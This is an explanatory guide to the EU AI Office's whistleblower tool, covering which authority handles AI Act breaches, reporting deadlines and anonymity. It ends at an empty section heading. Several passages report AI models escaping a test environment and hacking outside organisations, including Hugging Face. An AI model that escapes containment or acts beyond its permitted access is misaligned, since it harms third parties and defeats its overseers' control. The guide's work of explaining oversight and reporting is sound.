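# The EU AI Office whistleblower tool and the authorities that receive reports of AI Act breaches

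## What is the AI Act whistleblower tool, and why does it exist?

The AI Act whistleblower tool is a website where people who work for or with an AI company can tell the European Commission that the company may be breaking the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. The tool is run by the AI Office, the part of the Commission's digital directorate that supervises general-purpose AI models. These models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do a wide range of tasks, and companies build them into many products. The tool opened on 24 November 2025 (Agence Europe, *European Commission encourages whistleblowers to report potential abuses of AI systems*, 2025).

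Whistleblowers can write in any official EU language, attach documents and withhold their names, according to the European Commission's page on the tool. A secure inbox lets the AI Office ask anonymous whistleblowers questions, and lets them reply and check the progress of their report.

Employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies can use the tool, according to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026). *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), a commentary by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which advises people inside AI companies, adds suppliers. Users must have come across the information through their work. The Office welcomes reports of internal practices that may breach the Act and of anything else that could endanger fundamental rights, health or public trust. It can order corrections and impose fines under the AI Act on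 a narrower range of matters, so someone could send in a serious report and learn that it belongs with another authority.

The Office has two other forms, and both require a name. Anyone may use the complaint tool, but the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* page restricts it to AI systems and excludes complaints about the duties of model providers. Companies that build products on somebody else's model can complain about those duties through a separate form, described in the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The whistleblower tool is therefore the only one of the Office's forms that an ordinary employee can use to report a model provider they think is breaking the rules on models.

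### What the AI Act regulates, and who enforces it

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, treats models and systems separately. A model is the trained component that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A system is what people use. It combines a model with an interface, instructions, filters and connections to other software, and thousands of systems can use the same model. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that contains a GPT model.

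The rules for AI systems depend on the risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine practices that the Act bans, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and apps that produce fake nude images of real people. Companies may sell systems for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan, but the Act attaches duties to these systems. Chatbots and deepfakes carry lighter disclosure duties. A chatbot, for example, has to tell people that they are dealing with a machine.

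Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, pass certain information to the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and keep the model secure against theft and attack.

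A provider is a company that develops a model or system and puts it on the market. A deployer is whoever uses a system in its own professional work. A software firm that sells a tool for sorting job applications is a provider, and a bank that uses the tool in hiring is a deployer. If the software firm built its tool on a model from OpenAI, the Act also makes the firm a downstream provider, which means it is responsible for the tool and OpenAI is responsible for the model.

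Enforcement follows these lines only roughly. The AI Office supervises all general-purpose models and some systems, chiefly those made by the same company as the underlying model and those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National market surveillance authorities supervise most other systems. Their name is an old term from product safety law for the inspectors who check whether toys or machines on sale meet the rules.

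### What counts as an external report

A second law, the Whistleblower Directive of 2019, protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws that they learned of through their work. Koivula and Koch, in a guide for would-be whistleblowers, describe three routes under it. The first is an internal report to the employer, and organisations with 50 or more employees must have a channel for such reports. The second is an external report to a public authority. The third is public disclosure, for instance to a newspaper, which the Directive protects only under stricter conditions, such as an imminent danger to the public or an earlier report that prompted no action.

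An employee may report internally, externally or both at once, and does not have to warn the company first. A message through the AI Office's tool is an external report, but an unusual one, because the Directive requires member states to set up external channels and the AI Office is a department of the Commission. The AI Whistleblower Initiative points out that the Office adopted the Directive's confidentiality standards voluntarily, and calls it the first EU-level body to do so.

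The tool filled a known gap. Koivula and Koch wrote their guide before it existed, and could only say that direct reports to EU authorities were "likely possible" and that reporting through a national authority would probably give whistleblowers the strongest protection. They also mentioned that the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the Code of Practice, which explains how model providers can meet their duties, had recommended a dedicated channel to the AI Office.

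### Why the Office needs insiders

Most of what the Act requires of a model provider happens inside the company. Its own staff run the evaluations, judge the risks, write the documentation and decide which results to include. An outsider can test the finished product, but that will not reveal whether someone skipped an evaluation or left out unfavourable results. Three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, raised a similar concern in an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the letter argues that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to check them.

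Whether anyone outside a company learns of an AI incident can depend on the company's willingness to disclose it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped the test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, write that OpenAI disclosed the events to the public and the AI Office. They argue that the Act required this incident to be reported, but that its reporting duty may not cover similar incidents in future.

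But this case might have come out anyway, because the victim was outside the company and had its own servers and staff. If a model had instead escaped its test environment but stayed within the company's own network, only a handful of engineers and their managers would have known. If the managers had kept quiet, the AI Office would have found out only if an engineer reported it.

The AI Office can ask companies for information, and it sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk reports that by November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. But the answers to such questions are still the companies' own accounts, and the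 Office's staff have to know what to ask. The Office employs a little over 140 people, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. A single informed report can show them which document to demand.

As evidence that whistleblower programmes work, Koivula and Koch cite the one run by the US financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which they credit with more than 6.3 billion dollars in monetary sanctions since 2010. That evidence applies only partly to the AI Office, which pays informants nothing, while the American programme pays them, sometimes very well. Financial fraud also leaves a trail of accounts that regulators have decades of practice in reading. The argument that insiders have the information regulators need seems stronger than the American evidence.

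### The timeline, and eight months without legal protection

The Act's rules arrived in stages, and the tool opened in the middle of them.

| Date | What began |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans on AI practices |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 24 November 2025 | The whistleblower tool |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act |
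| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office's enforcement powers, and the Whistleblower Directive's cover for reports of AI Act breaches |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | The main duties for high-risk systems, in two groups |

The Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, widened the range of systems that the AI Office alone supervises and postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. Because of the delay, the AI Act's data-quality rules for recruitment tools do not apply until December 2027. A person who sees today that such a tool was trained on badly skewed data may have found a breach of discrimination or data protection law, but not of those rules.

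For a little over eight months, from November 2025 to August 2026, the Commission was inviting people to report breaches of rules already in force, while the law that would protect them for doing so did not yet apply. That law is Article 87 of the AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons* reproduces. It is a single sentence that applies the Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements and to the people who make them. The legislators brought the duties of model providers forward to August 2025 but gave Article 87 no early date, so it had to wait for the Act's general starting date a year later.

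The Law Society Gazette's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025) quotes the Commission's warning that protection against retaliation would cover reports of AI Act infringements only from 2 August 2026. Until then, according to Pingen, the primary safeguard was confidentiality, which protected whistleblowers as long as their employers did not find out who they were.

Under the Directive, an employer may not dismiss, demote, transfer or harass someone because of a protected report. If the employer does take action against the person, it has to prove that the report was not the reason. In the spring of 2026, someone whose name leaked did not yet have these protections solely on the ground that their report concerned the AI Act.

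An important exception was that the Directive already applied to breaches of EU law on product safety, consumer protection, personal data and information security, and many problems at an AI company involve one of these areas. An engineer who reported that a chatbot was exposing its users' private conversations could probably rely on the data protection category, but it would have been harder to find a category for a report that the company had skipped a required evaluation of a model's ability to help with biological weapons.

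The AI Whistleblower Initiative argued that the AI Act is a product safety law, which would have brought every AI Act report under the Directive from the start. The argument has some basis, since much of the Act borrows from product safety law. But the Commission's warning suggested otherwise, and a whistleblower who relied on the argument and lost their job would have had to test it in a national court.

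The Commission's wording also leaves it unclear whether the Directive helps someone who reported in April 2026 and faced retaliation from their employer in September, because the warning can be read as referring to the date of the report or the date of the breach. The gap also did not close for everybody in August. The Initiative notes that the protection depends on an employment relationship under EU law. Many of the leading model providers are American, and an employee in California may use the tool but gets no EU protection against retaliation.

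The Office's powers also arrived late. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) dates the start of enforcement against model providers to 2 August 2026. Before then, the Office could read a report and prepare, but could not fine a model provider over it. The earliest reporters therefore took the largest personal risk when the Office could do the least about their reports, and a person with no urgent danger to report had good reason to wait until August.

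### How the launch was received

Organisations that support whistleblowers welcomed the tool at once. The AI Whistleblower Initiative called it "excellent news" and said it was the world's first whistleblowing channel dedicated to AI. It thought the tool was better than the Commission's existing channels for the EU's digital platform laws, and it hoped companies would improve their internal channels once employees had somewhere else to go. It also quoted two anonymous employees of leading AI companies who wanted an official place to take concerns. One said that such a channel would make whistleblowing routine and expected.

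The Initiative disclosed in its post that it was a "contributing stakeholder" in developing the channel and gave expert input while the Office was drafting its policies and communications. Its praise for the confidentiality policy is therefore partly praise for a text it had advised on. Koch, who co-wrote the guide for whistleblowers, founded the Initiative. The Initiative also acknowledges that it cannot verify the protections in practice and that the Office has yet to prove it is capable of enforcement, and it advises insiders to see a lawyer before they send anything.

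Blueprint for Free Speech, a group that campaigns for whistleblowers, had been asking for such a channel. Its article *EU launches world’s first whistleblower mailbox for AI* cites Lukasz Krupski, a former Tesla employee who leaked internal files and won the group's 2023 prize, as proof that regulators of powerful companies need insiders. The article urges other countries to copy the Commission and says that California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, falls short of the standard. It misleadingly describes protection against retaliation as a power of the AI Office. That protection comes from the national laws that implement the Directive, and a dismissed employee would have to invoke those laws at home. Koivula and Koch warn that some member states may be slow to include the AI Act in those laws.

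Both organisations judged the Commission's published promises on launch day, before anyone could have sent a report and received an answer. Blueprint's list of what an AI channel needs includes enough staff to understand the technical issues that insiders raise, but there was no evidence yet of whether this channel had them.

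## Which breaches go to the AI Office, and which to a national authority?

The AI Office can act only on breaches within its own remit, and the nature of the fault does not settle whether a breach falls within it. If an AI lab and a small software firm sold identical recruitment tools with identical faults, the AI Office would supervise the lab and a national authority would supervise the firm. A person with something to report can usually find the right recipient by asking three questions in order:

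1. Does the breach concern a general-purpose model, for instance how its provider tested or documented it? If so, the AI Office is responsible.
2. Does it concern a system whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, or belongs to the same corporate group as the company that did? If so, the AI Office is responsible, with four exceptions.
3. Is the system a very large online platform or search engine, or part of one? If so, the AI Office is responsible, and the four exceptions do not apply.

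If the answer to each of these questions is no, the report belongs with a national market surveillance authority. Customers who only use an AI system usually answer to a national authority too, regardless of who made the system. EU institutions answer to the European Data Protection Supervisor, the independent body that oversees how they handle personal data.

### Breaches that concern a model

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* reproduces the rule that the Commission has exclusive powers to enforce the duties of model providers and must entrust the work to the AI Office. A national authority may ask the Commission to use those powers. If an engineer at a French lab tells a French authority about a skipped evaluation, that authority can do no more about the model than ask the Commission to act.

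It is harder to tell where reports about unreleased models should go. Article 2(8) of the Act, as consolidated in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model or system reaches the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Lab employees see a good deal of worrying behaviour at this stage, and it is not clear how much of it they can usefully report.

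The AI Office is already in a dispute over whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the question arose in the Commission's investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which it was conducting because the companies' AI agents had hacked outside organisations. Lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for testing puts it out of the Act's reach, according to Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026). The AI Office still sent both companies formal requests after judging the documents they had handed over voluntarily insufficient.

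The exemption should not help a company that skips an evaluation and then releases the model, because the duty to evaluate applies to models on the market. Someone worried about a model that the company has never released can still send a report, but the company's lawyers will probably argue that the Office has no jurisdiction.

### Systems from the company that made the model

The Digital Omnibus rewrote Article 75(1), which divides the supervision of AI systems between the AI Office and national authorities. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Office alone supervises a system based on a general-purpose model if the same provider developed both, or if the two providers belong to the same undertaking. The law firm A&O Shearman gives the example of a developer's own chatbot.

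In competition law, an "undertaking" is a single economic unit, normally a parent company and the subsidiaries it controls. A lab therefore cannot avoid the Office's supervision of its chatbot by selling it through a subsidiary. A company that holds a minority stake in a lab and builds products on the lab's models would probably count as a separate undertaking, so national authorities would supervise those products. They would also supervise a narrow program that the lab itself built without a general-purpose model, such as one that only detects faulty welds.

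Four kinds of system stay with national authorities even when one company made both the system and the model.

Regulated products are the largest group. Annex I of the Act lists EU safety laws for products such as medical devices, toys, lifts, machinery and aircraft, and the AI Office does not supervise AI systems related to those products. For machinery and aircraft, most of the AI Act does not apply directly to high-risk systems. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028, so an engineer who reports a fault in the AI that keeps a factory robot from hitting people will be reporting a breach of machinery law.

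The next exception is AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure, such as the supply of electricity, gas or water, or the management of road traffic.

The exception for police forces, border authorities and financial institutions depends on who provides the system. If a lab builds an analysis tool on its own model and sells it to the police, the lab is the provider, so the AI Office supervises the lab and a national authority supervises the police. The exception applies only if the police develop both the tool and the model. Few forces will ever do that, so the exception is more likely to matter for a large bank.

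This exception is also badly drafted. It applies "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)", but that paragraph deals only with financial institutions (European Commission, *Article 74*). Read literally, the condition would leave police and border authorities with no exception, so the legislators presumably meant it to limit only the part about finance. Article 74(6) also covers only high-risk systems. If a bank trained its own general-purpose model, breaches involving its credit scorer would therefore go to a national authority, but breaches involving an ordinary customer-service chatbot built on the same model would go to the AI Office.

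Finally, national authorities still supervise systems for the administration of justice, such as those that help judges research the law. Point 8 of Annex III groups these with systems meant to influence elections, but the exception covers only the justice systems. The AI Office would therefore supervise a lab that built an election-influencing system on its own model.

The Commission's complaint tool does not give the full list of these exceptions. Its introductory page gives none of them and refers only to systems under the Office's exclusive competence. PPC Land, a trade publication on online advertising, reports that the form itself excludes Annex I, critical infrastructure and point 8 of Annex III, and points out that this list is shorter than the one in the law. The Regulation's text confirms that the form leaves out police forces, border authorities and financial institutions. The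 form also excludes all of point 8, which is more than the Regulation excludes. Someone with evidence about a lab's election-influencing system could therefore conclude from the form that the AI Office is the wrong recipient, when it is the right one because the Regulation prevails over the form.

### Systems inside large platforms

The Digital Omnibus also made the AI Office responsible for every AI system that is, or is part of, a very large online platform or search engine. This applies regardless of who developed the model, and even if the system doesn't use a general-purpose model. The Commission designates these platforms and search engines under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. PPC Land lists Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok, LinkedIn, Amazon's store, Google Search and Bing among those designated. While the proposal was still under negotiation, the European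 Parliamentary Research Service (2026) described it as a further centralisation of enforcement.

According to the recitals, which explain the Regulation's articles, the AI Office should begin its assessment of such systems with the risk assessments and audits that the Digital Services Act already requires of the platform. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

According to the same recital, information obtained under either the AI Act or the Digital Services Act may be used to enforce the other only if the company agrees. It is unclear whether this covers documents that a whistleblower sends in unprompted. Someone whose evidence bears on both laws would be safer reporting under both. The Commission has a separate whistleblower channel for the Digital Services Act.

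### Customers and EU institutions

The AI Office's exclusive competence covers providers, and covers deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the same undertaking. When Google's own staff use a Google system at work, the AI Office supervises that use too. When a hospital, law firm or bank uses the same system, a national authority supervises the customer, while the AI Office supervises Google. PPC Land gives the example of advertisers, who remain under their national regulators when they run campaigns with a platform's AI tools.

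The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page describes the tool as open to people connected to providers, whereas *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a summary by Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, also mentions deployers that the AI Office supervises directly. Both are correct, but these deployers are companies in the provider's own group. An employee of an insurer that misuses ChatGPT should therefore go to a national authority.

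The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises the AI systems that EU institutions, bodies and agencies put into service or use, and the recitals state that the AI Office's competence does not cover these systems. An official who thinks the Commission is using AI unlawfully therefore does not have to report it to a Commission department. The EDPS (2026) has also listed the bodies that protect fundamental rights within the EU institutions, including the European Ombudsman. These bodies can request information about high-risk systems when they need it for their work.

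### Which duties a company can breach today

Reporting a breach to the right authority is of little use if the duty does not apply yet. As of December 2026, the rules on models, the bans and the transparency duties apply, but the main duties for high-risk systems do not.

The bans cover providers and deployers of any size. The newest concerns non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks it by selling a system for generating such material, or one that foreseeably and repeatedly produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system in order to make such material. The provider's engineers will often know whether the safeguards were reasonable when outsiders do not.

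The transparency duties took effect on 2 August 2026. According to Reed Smith, a law firm, they cover AI that interacts directly with people, AI-generated content, deepfakes, and systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric traits. Providers with a content generator already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to its output.

Companies must also support their staff's understanding of AI, but since the Digital Omnibus they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A breach would be hard to prove unless a company had done nothing.

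The duties for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I. Some systems may remain exempt for longer, because the duties do not apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Selling one unit is enough, so a firm that lawfully sells its first copy of a recruitment tool in November 2027 can go on selling the same design without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An insider who reports a high-risk system in 2028 will need to know when the first unit went on sale and how the design has changed since.

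For now, national authorities can enforce the bans and the transparency duties against most deployers and against providers outside the AI Office's remit. The bans cover some serious matters, such as emotion recognition at work and social scoring. But most of the problems that an employee of an ordinary AI company is likely to notice fall under the high-risk rules, which national authorities cannot yet enforce. Examples are skewed training data, poor accuracy and missing human oversight in a system that makes decisions about people. For now, an employee who finds such a problem has to rely on other laws, which may have different enforcers.

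### Six cases

A developer at an AI lab learns that the lab has removed the notice telling users of its chatbot that they are talking to a machine. The lab made both the chatbot and the model, so a report goes to the AI Office, which can act on it now. If a travel agency had built a booking assistant on the lab's model and left out the notice, the agency would be the provider of the assistant, and the report would go to a national authority.

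A data scientist at a bank finds that its credit scorer, which the bank built on a model bought from an AI lab, gives lower scores to applicants from certain districts. Because the bank and the lab are separate companies, the breach is a matter for a national authority. According to the recital that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, this is normally the country's financial supervisor, unless the member state has chosen another authority. The ECB (2026), which supervises banks' information technology risks, has called for close coordination with these authorities. But the AI Act's duties for credit scorers do not apply until December 2027, and they may never apply to this scorer if the bank keeps its design as it is. For now, the data scientist has a stronger case under data protection or discrimination law.

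An engineer at a large video platform might have evidence that its recommender, the software that chooses what each user sees, steers people in financial distress towards ruinous loans. The AI Office would be responsible because the recommender is part of a designated platform. It could act under the ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities if the recommender distorts their behaviour and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. If the evidence does not show this, the engineer may still be able to report the problem under the Digital Services Act.

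An office worker discovers that their employer uses software to infer staff's emotions from their faces during video calls. The Act bans this at work except for medical or safety reasons, and the ban already applies. The employer is a deployer, so the worker should report it to the national authority, which can act on it now. Software that scores the mood of written emails is probably outside the ban, because the Act defines emotion recognition by its use of biometric data, such as faces. If the software came from a lab that built it on its own model, the AI Office would supervise the lab's sale of it. The national authority could then ask the Office to take up that part of the case, and the Office would have four months to reply that it intended to act or explain why it did not.

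If a safety researcher knows that a lab released a model in the EU without evaluating it for dangerous capabilities, the report should go to the AI Office, because only the Office can enforce the duty to evaluate. That duty applies only to models with systemic risk, so the researcher should first check whether the model is one of them. The release date also matters, because Article 111 of the Act gives providers until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

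In the last case, reports go to two recipients. A manufacturer uses a lab's general-purpose model to build a device that reads X-rays. The model sometimes invents findings, and the lab knew this but left it out of the information it gave the manufacturer. A report about the lab's omission goes to the AI Office, which can act on it now, because the omission concerns the model. A report about the device goes to a national authority, and would do so even if the lab had made the device. The AI Act's duties for the device start only in August 2028, but EU law on medical devices already applies to it. An employee of the lab could report the omission through the whistleblower tool. It is less clear that an employee of the manufacturer could, because the tool is for people professionally connected to the model's provider, and the manufacturer is only the lab's customer. The manufacturer can use the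 complaint form for downstream providers.

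## What happens to a report after it is sent?

Someone who reports through the whistleblower tool should hear from the AI Office at least three times. The Office confirms that it has received the report, then says whether it is competent to handle it, and later gives feedback on what it has done. Anonymous whistleblowers have to log in to the secure inbox on the tool's website to read these messages.

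Imagine an engineer at an AI lab whose newest model counts as a model with systemic risk. She knows that the lab tested an early version for its ability to carry out cyberattacks, trained it further, and released it in the EU without repeating the tests. Only the AI Office can enforce the duty to evaluate models, so she has found the right recipient. If she sends her report on Monday 1 March 2027, the deadlines that Pingen lists work out like this:

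| Latest date | What the engineer should find in the inbox |
|---|---|
| Wednesday 10 March 2027 | Confirmation of receipt (seven working days) |
| Friday 19 March 2027 | A decision on whether the AI Office is competent (fourteen working days) |
| Tuesday 1 June 2027 | Feedback on follow-up measures (three months) |
| Wednesday 1 September 2027 | The same feedback, in exceptional circumstances (six months) |

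Every period in the table runs from the day she sends the report. If the three months run from the confirmation instead, as they do for reports to an employer under the Whistleblower Directive, the feedback could come as late as 10 June, or 10 September in an exceptional case.

### Writing the report

The engineer could also wait until she has left the lab to report. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) quotes the Commission's FAQ, which lists former employees as well as current ones. The Commission restricts the tool to people professionally connected to a provider, so Captain Compliance's *EU’s New AI Act Whistleblower Tool Goes Live*, a blog post by a company that sells privacy compliance services, is wrong to say that anyone inside or outside a company may report. An anonymous whistleblower can't show a contract or payslip without giving up their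 anonymity, so they probably have to make the connection believable in the report itself.

According to the Captain Compliance post, the form asks for a description of the system, the level of risk and the evidence. The post is wrong about who may report, so it may be wrong about this too, but the Office could hardly assess a report without this information. The engineer's report would be most useful if she named the two versions of the model, gave the dates of the tests and the release, and identified the internal records that show nobody repeated the tests. If she writes only that the lab is careless about cyberattacks, the Office will have little to ask the lab for.

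The tool accepts material "in any relevant format", according to the Commission, quoted in the Law Society Gazette. Agence Europe reports that it also has built-in translation. She could therefore describe the problem in Estonian and attach test logs in English.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative explains that the Directive protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe, when they reported, that their information was true and might show a breach. She therefore does not need proof, and she can still qualify for protection if the lab did repeat the tests and she never heard about it. The Office can also assess and reply to a report from someone who has no protection.

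Many AI companies have their staff sign non-disclosure agreements. The Directive lets people override such an agreement if they reasonably believe they must disclose the information to reveal the breach, but it does not excuse crimes committed to obtain it. The engineer can attach test logs she uses in her job, but she should not break into a manager's account to look for emails.

Someone who is unsure whether to report can ask the Office a question first. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative, the Office offers advice on the process and on whether the tool is the right channel. Before naming the lab or attaching anything, the engineer could ask whether the Office handles reports of untested changes to a model.

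### The inbox login

Captain Compliance writes that the tool gives each whistleblower a case ID to follow up on the report. Similar reporting systems usually pair the ID with a password. An anonymous whistleblower should write down the login details before closing the page and keep them off any work device. The Office probably cannot restore a lost login, because it has no name or email address to check a request against.

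People who never return to the inbox miss the confirmation, the decision on whether the Office has the power to act, the feedback and any questions. The questions matter most for the case. For instance, the lab might argue that the further training was too slight to affect the model's hacking ability. The engineer may know whether anyone at the lab believed this at the time, or whether a manager came up with it after the release. If she doesn't answer the Office's questions, it has to rely on the lab's account or find another source.

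The confirmation is also useful as evidence. The Directive protects people who report anonymously and whose employers later identify them, but they may have to show that they reported before the employer acted against them. A dated confirmation would help them do this, but someone who has lost the login may be unable to produce it.

The engineer could read the promised messages by logging in on the dates in the table, but questions can arrive at any time. So it would make sense to check the inbox about once a week until the feedback comes.

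### The first three weeks

The first deadline may be seven calendar days rather than seven working days. The AI Whistleblower Initiative gives it as "7 days", which would make the engineer's confirmation due on 8 March instead of 10 March. On its page about the tool, the European Commission promises updates but gives no deadlines.

Pingen's version is probably more exact, because it specifies working days for both early deadlines and includes the decision on competence, which the Initiative leaves out. The Initiative mentions the seven days only in brackets, in a list of the tool's strengths. The Directive also gives national authorities seven calendar days to acknowledge an external report, so the Initiative may have assumed that the Office had adopted the same period. The difference matters little, since it is only two days in the engineer's case, and it is safer to wait for the later date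 before worrying.

The confirmation shows only that the report has arrived. Deciding who is competent to handle it can take more thought. The engineer's report should be easy to assign, but a report about a chatbot sold by a company that a lab partly owns could be much harder, because the whistleblower may not know whether the two companies belong to the same undertaking.

If the Office tells the engineer on 19 March that it is competent, it has decided only that a breach of this kind would be its responsibility. It has not yet decided whether to investigate or whether she is right.

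### When a report reaches the wrong authority

Suppose a developer at a small software firm uses the tool to report that the firm's customer-service chatbot, built on another company's model, poses as a human. A national authority supervises the firm, so the AI Office should tell the developer within fourteen working days that the case is outside its jurisdiction. The AI Whistleblower Initiative says the Office refers such cases to the appropriate channel in a member state.

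It is less clear whether the Office asks the whistleblower before forwarding a report. For its complaint tool, the European Commission says it may refer a case to a national market surveillance authority, or to an authority that protects fundamental rights, if the complainant has agreed and a referral is appropriate. PPC Land points out that the privacy statement for downstream providers instead lets the Commission pass a complaint on where the law permits and in line with what it has told the complainant. For whistleblowers, the Initiative mentions only that the Office needs consent before it shares identifying information with third parties. The Office might therefore think it can forward a report without asking once it has removed anything that identifies the whistleblower. A developer who cares about this should state in the report whether the Office may forward it.

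If the AI Office refers an anonymous report to a national authority, the whistleblower may also lose the ability to answer questions about it. The inbox belongs to the Commission's tool, so the national authority would presumably have to send its questions through the AI Office or do without answers. The whistleblower would be better off making a new report directly to the national authority, if it accepts anonymous ones. That authority then has its own deadlines under the Directive, normally seven days to acknowledge the report and three months to give feedback.

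CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* notes that the AI Office's tools do not replace the national ones. Someone whose case clearly belongs with a national authority can save up to three weeks by going there first. A developer who never checks the inbox may believe for months that the AI Office is looking into the chatbot, when the Office has already written to say that it can't.

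### What counts as feedback

Pingen writes that whistleblowers get feedback on "follow-up measures" within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances. The AI Whistleblower Initiative describes the same commitment as updates on the results of the investigation, which may come more often. But the Directive defines feedback as information about the action an authority has taken or plans to take, and its reasons. If the Office uses the word in the same sense, the engineer could log in on 1 June and learn only that the Office has asked the lab for documents. She should not expect the result of an investigation by then, or even by September.

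Neither account gives a deadline for the Office to close a case. Under the Directive, a country may let its authorities close a report without further action if the breach is clearly minor, but they must then give the whistleblower their reasons. The Office may well do the same. If it closes the engineer's case without an explanation, she can ask for one through the inbox, but it is not clear that she has a right to an answer.

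The deadlines are voluntary, because the Directive sets deadlines only for national authorities. If 1 September passed without feedback, the engineer could first ask through the inbox. She could then complain to the European Ombudsman, who examines poor administration by EU institutions but can't force the Office to act. The Ombudsman does not accept anonymous complaints, so she would have to give her name, although she could ask for confidential treatment.

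If the Office stays silent, the engineer might also eventually be able to speak to a journalist and keep her legal protection. The Directive protects people who go to the press after an external report if no authority takes appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. It also protects people who report to EU bodies on the same conditions as those who report to national authorities. But those time limits were set for national authorities, and a court might not apply them to the AI Office's voluntary deadline. She should ask a lawyer before relying on this protection, especially since the Office may have taken action that she doesn't know about.

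### How the two named channels compare

The AI Office's other two channels rest on Articles 85 and 89(2) of the AI Act.

| Channel | Who may use it | What it covers | Can the sender be anonymous? | What the sender gets back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower tool | People professionally connected to a provider | General-purpose models, and AI systems that the Office supervises | Yes | A secure inbox, confirmation of receipt, a decision on competence, and feedback within three to six months |
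| Complaint tool (Article 85) | Any person or organisation | AI systems that the Office alone supervises | No | A reference number, and notice if the complaint is outside the Office's remit |
| Email route (Article 89(2)) | Downstream providers | Duties of model providers under Articles 53 to 55 | No | A reference number, and notice if the complaint is outside the remit or ineligible |

The Commission promises more to whistleblowers than to people who complain under their own names. Its pages on the two channels for named complaints give no deadline for a reply and do not promise feedback on what the Office does with a complaint it accepts.

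The European Commission's complaint tool has a form that requires the country where the incident happened and a detailed description of the alleged breach. Supporting documents are optional. A parent who finds that a lab's own chatbot poses as a human friend to their child could fill in the form without technical knowledge.

The email route has more requirements. A company must send the European Commission a signed form that explains why it counts as a downstream provider and gives reasons and enough information to assess the alleged breach. The company often depends on the supplier it is complaining about. According to PPC Land, the Commission keeps personal data from the complaint for ten years after closing the file, then transfers the file to its historical archives. The model provider can also see the file when it defends itself. A start-up whose only product runs on a lab's model might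 prefer to tolerate poor documentation or change suppliers, and PPC Land expects such concerns to affect how often companies use the route.

As the table shows, members of the public have no complaint channel for breaches of Articles 53 to 55, the rules on models. This is a large gap because these articles contain the duties on copyright, training data, dangerous capabilities and serious incidents. A university researcher who finds that a released model gives detailed help with biological weapons has no form for reporting it, unless they work with the provider.

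The gap comes from the AI Act. Under Article 85, complaints go to market surveillance authorities, which do not enforce the rules on models, and Article 89(2) gives only downstream providers the right to complain about model providers. For example, a novelist who believes that a lab has no proper copyright policy cannot use any of the three channels, but a newspaper with the same grievance can use the email route if it offers readers a chatbot built on the lab's model. The novelist can still write to the AI Office or ask a national authority to raise the matter with the Commission, but neither step entitles the novelist to a reference number or a decision on the complaint.

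## How well is the reporter's identity protected?

Whistleblowers who use the AI Office's tool can stay anonymous or give their name. If they stay anonymous, their protection depends on the platform, their device and what they put in the report. If they give their name, they rely on the Office's staff, and the rules that staff work under, to keep it confidential. An anonymous whistleblower can give their name later through the inbox, but cannot become anonymous to the Office again after that.

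The EDPS's *Guidelines on processing personal information within a whistleblowing procedure* (2016), which concern reports by the EU institutions' own staff, recommend that whistleblowers identify themselves so that the institution can protect them from retaliation and ask them questions. These reasons are weaker here, because the inbox already lets the AI Office question an anonymous person, and the Office can't stop a private company from dismissing someone. But if the Office doesn't know who wrote a report, it may not know which details would identify them, so an anonymous whistleblower should point those details out.

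### Encryption and the keys

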